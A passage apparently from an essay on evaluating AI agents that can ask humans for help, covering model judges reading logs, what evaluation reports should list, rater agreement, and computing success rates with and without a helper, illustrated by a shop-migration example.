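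*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* considers the objection that model judges bring back the problems they are supposed to solve, and replies that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a long task. This argument is convincing for refusals, but less so for missing questions. To see that an agent should have asked, the judge has to notice that information is missing, which many agents on HiL-Bench failed to do. A model judge might accept the agent's plausible assumption unless the evaluator gives it a list of the gaps.

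### What a report should contain

A report should quote the delegation instruction exactly, since small changes in wording can change how often an agent asks for help. It should also quote any instructions the helper had about which questions to answer.

It should also list every request and answer, with the time and what the helper knew about the task. The list should include unrequested help and any cases the evaluator found where the agent guessed instead of asking. Each entry should say what the agent did next, because agents don't always use the answers they get. In 33 cases on information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked about a requirement the user had left out, but they then met it in only ten.

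At least two people should independently classify the requests and guesses, and the report should give their chance-corrected agreement and list the disputed cases. Dubois and colleagues advise that human raters shouldn't know what an automatic scanner decided or what result the researchers expect. Hiding whether the run succeeded would also help, since a guess can look more reasonable when it turned out to be right.

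Finally, the report should give separate success rates for runs assigned a helper and runs assigned none. Comparing runs in which the agent asked for help with runs in which it didn't would be misleading, because agents may ask more often on harder tasks, as they did in *PersonaCUABench*.

Suppose the shop agent makes 20 attempts with nobody to ask and succeeds in five. In 20 more attempts with the owner available, it succeeds in 15, but the judges decide that she did part of the migration in three of the successful runs. The report should give a success rate of 25% without help and 75% with any help. With help on incidental obstacles only, the rate would be between 60% and 75%, because the agent might have succeeded in those three runs anyway. If the judges disagree about whether she did part of the work in one more successful run, the lower figure falls to 55%.

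If a task is too expensive to repeat, the evaluator could save a copy of the agent's virtual machine just before each human answer and let the copy continue without that answer. This would show whether the agent could have managed alone from that point. The method would work for a migration between two programs on the same machine, but not for an App Store submission, because the copy would send Apple a second one.
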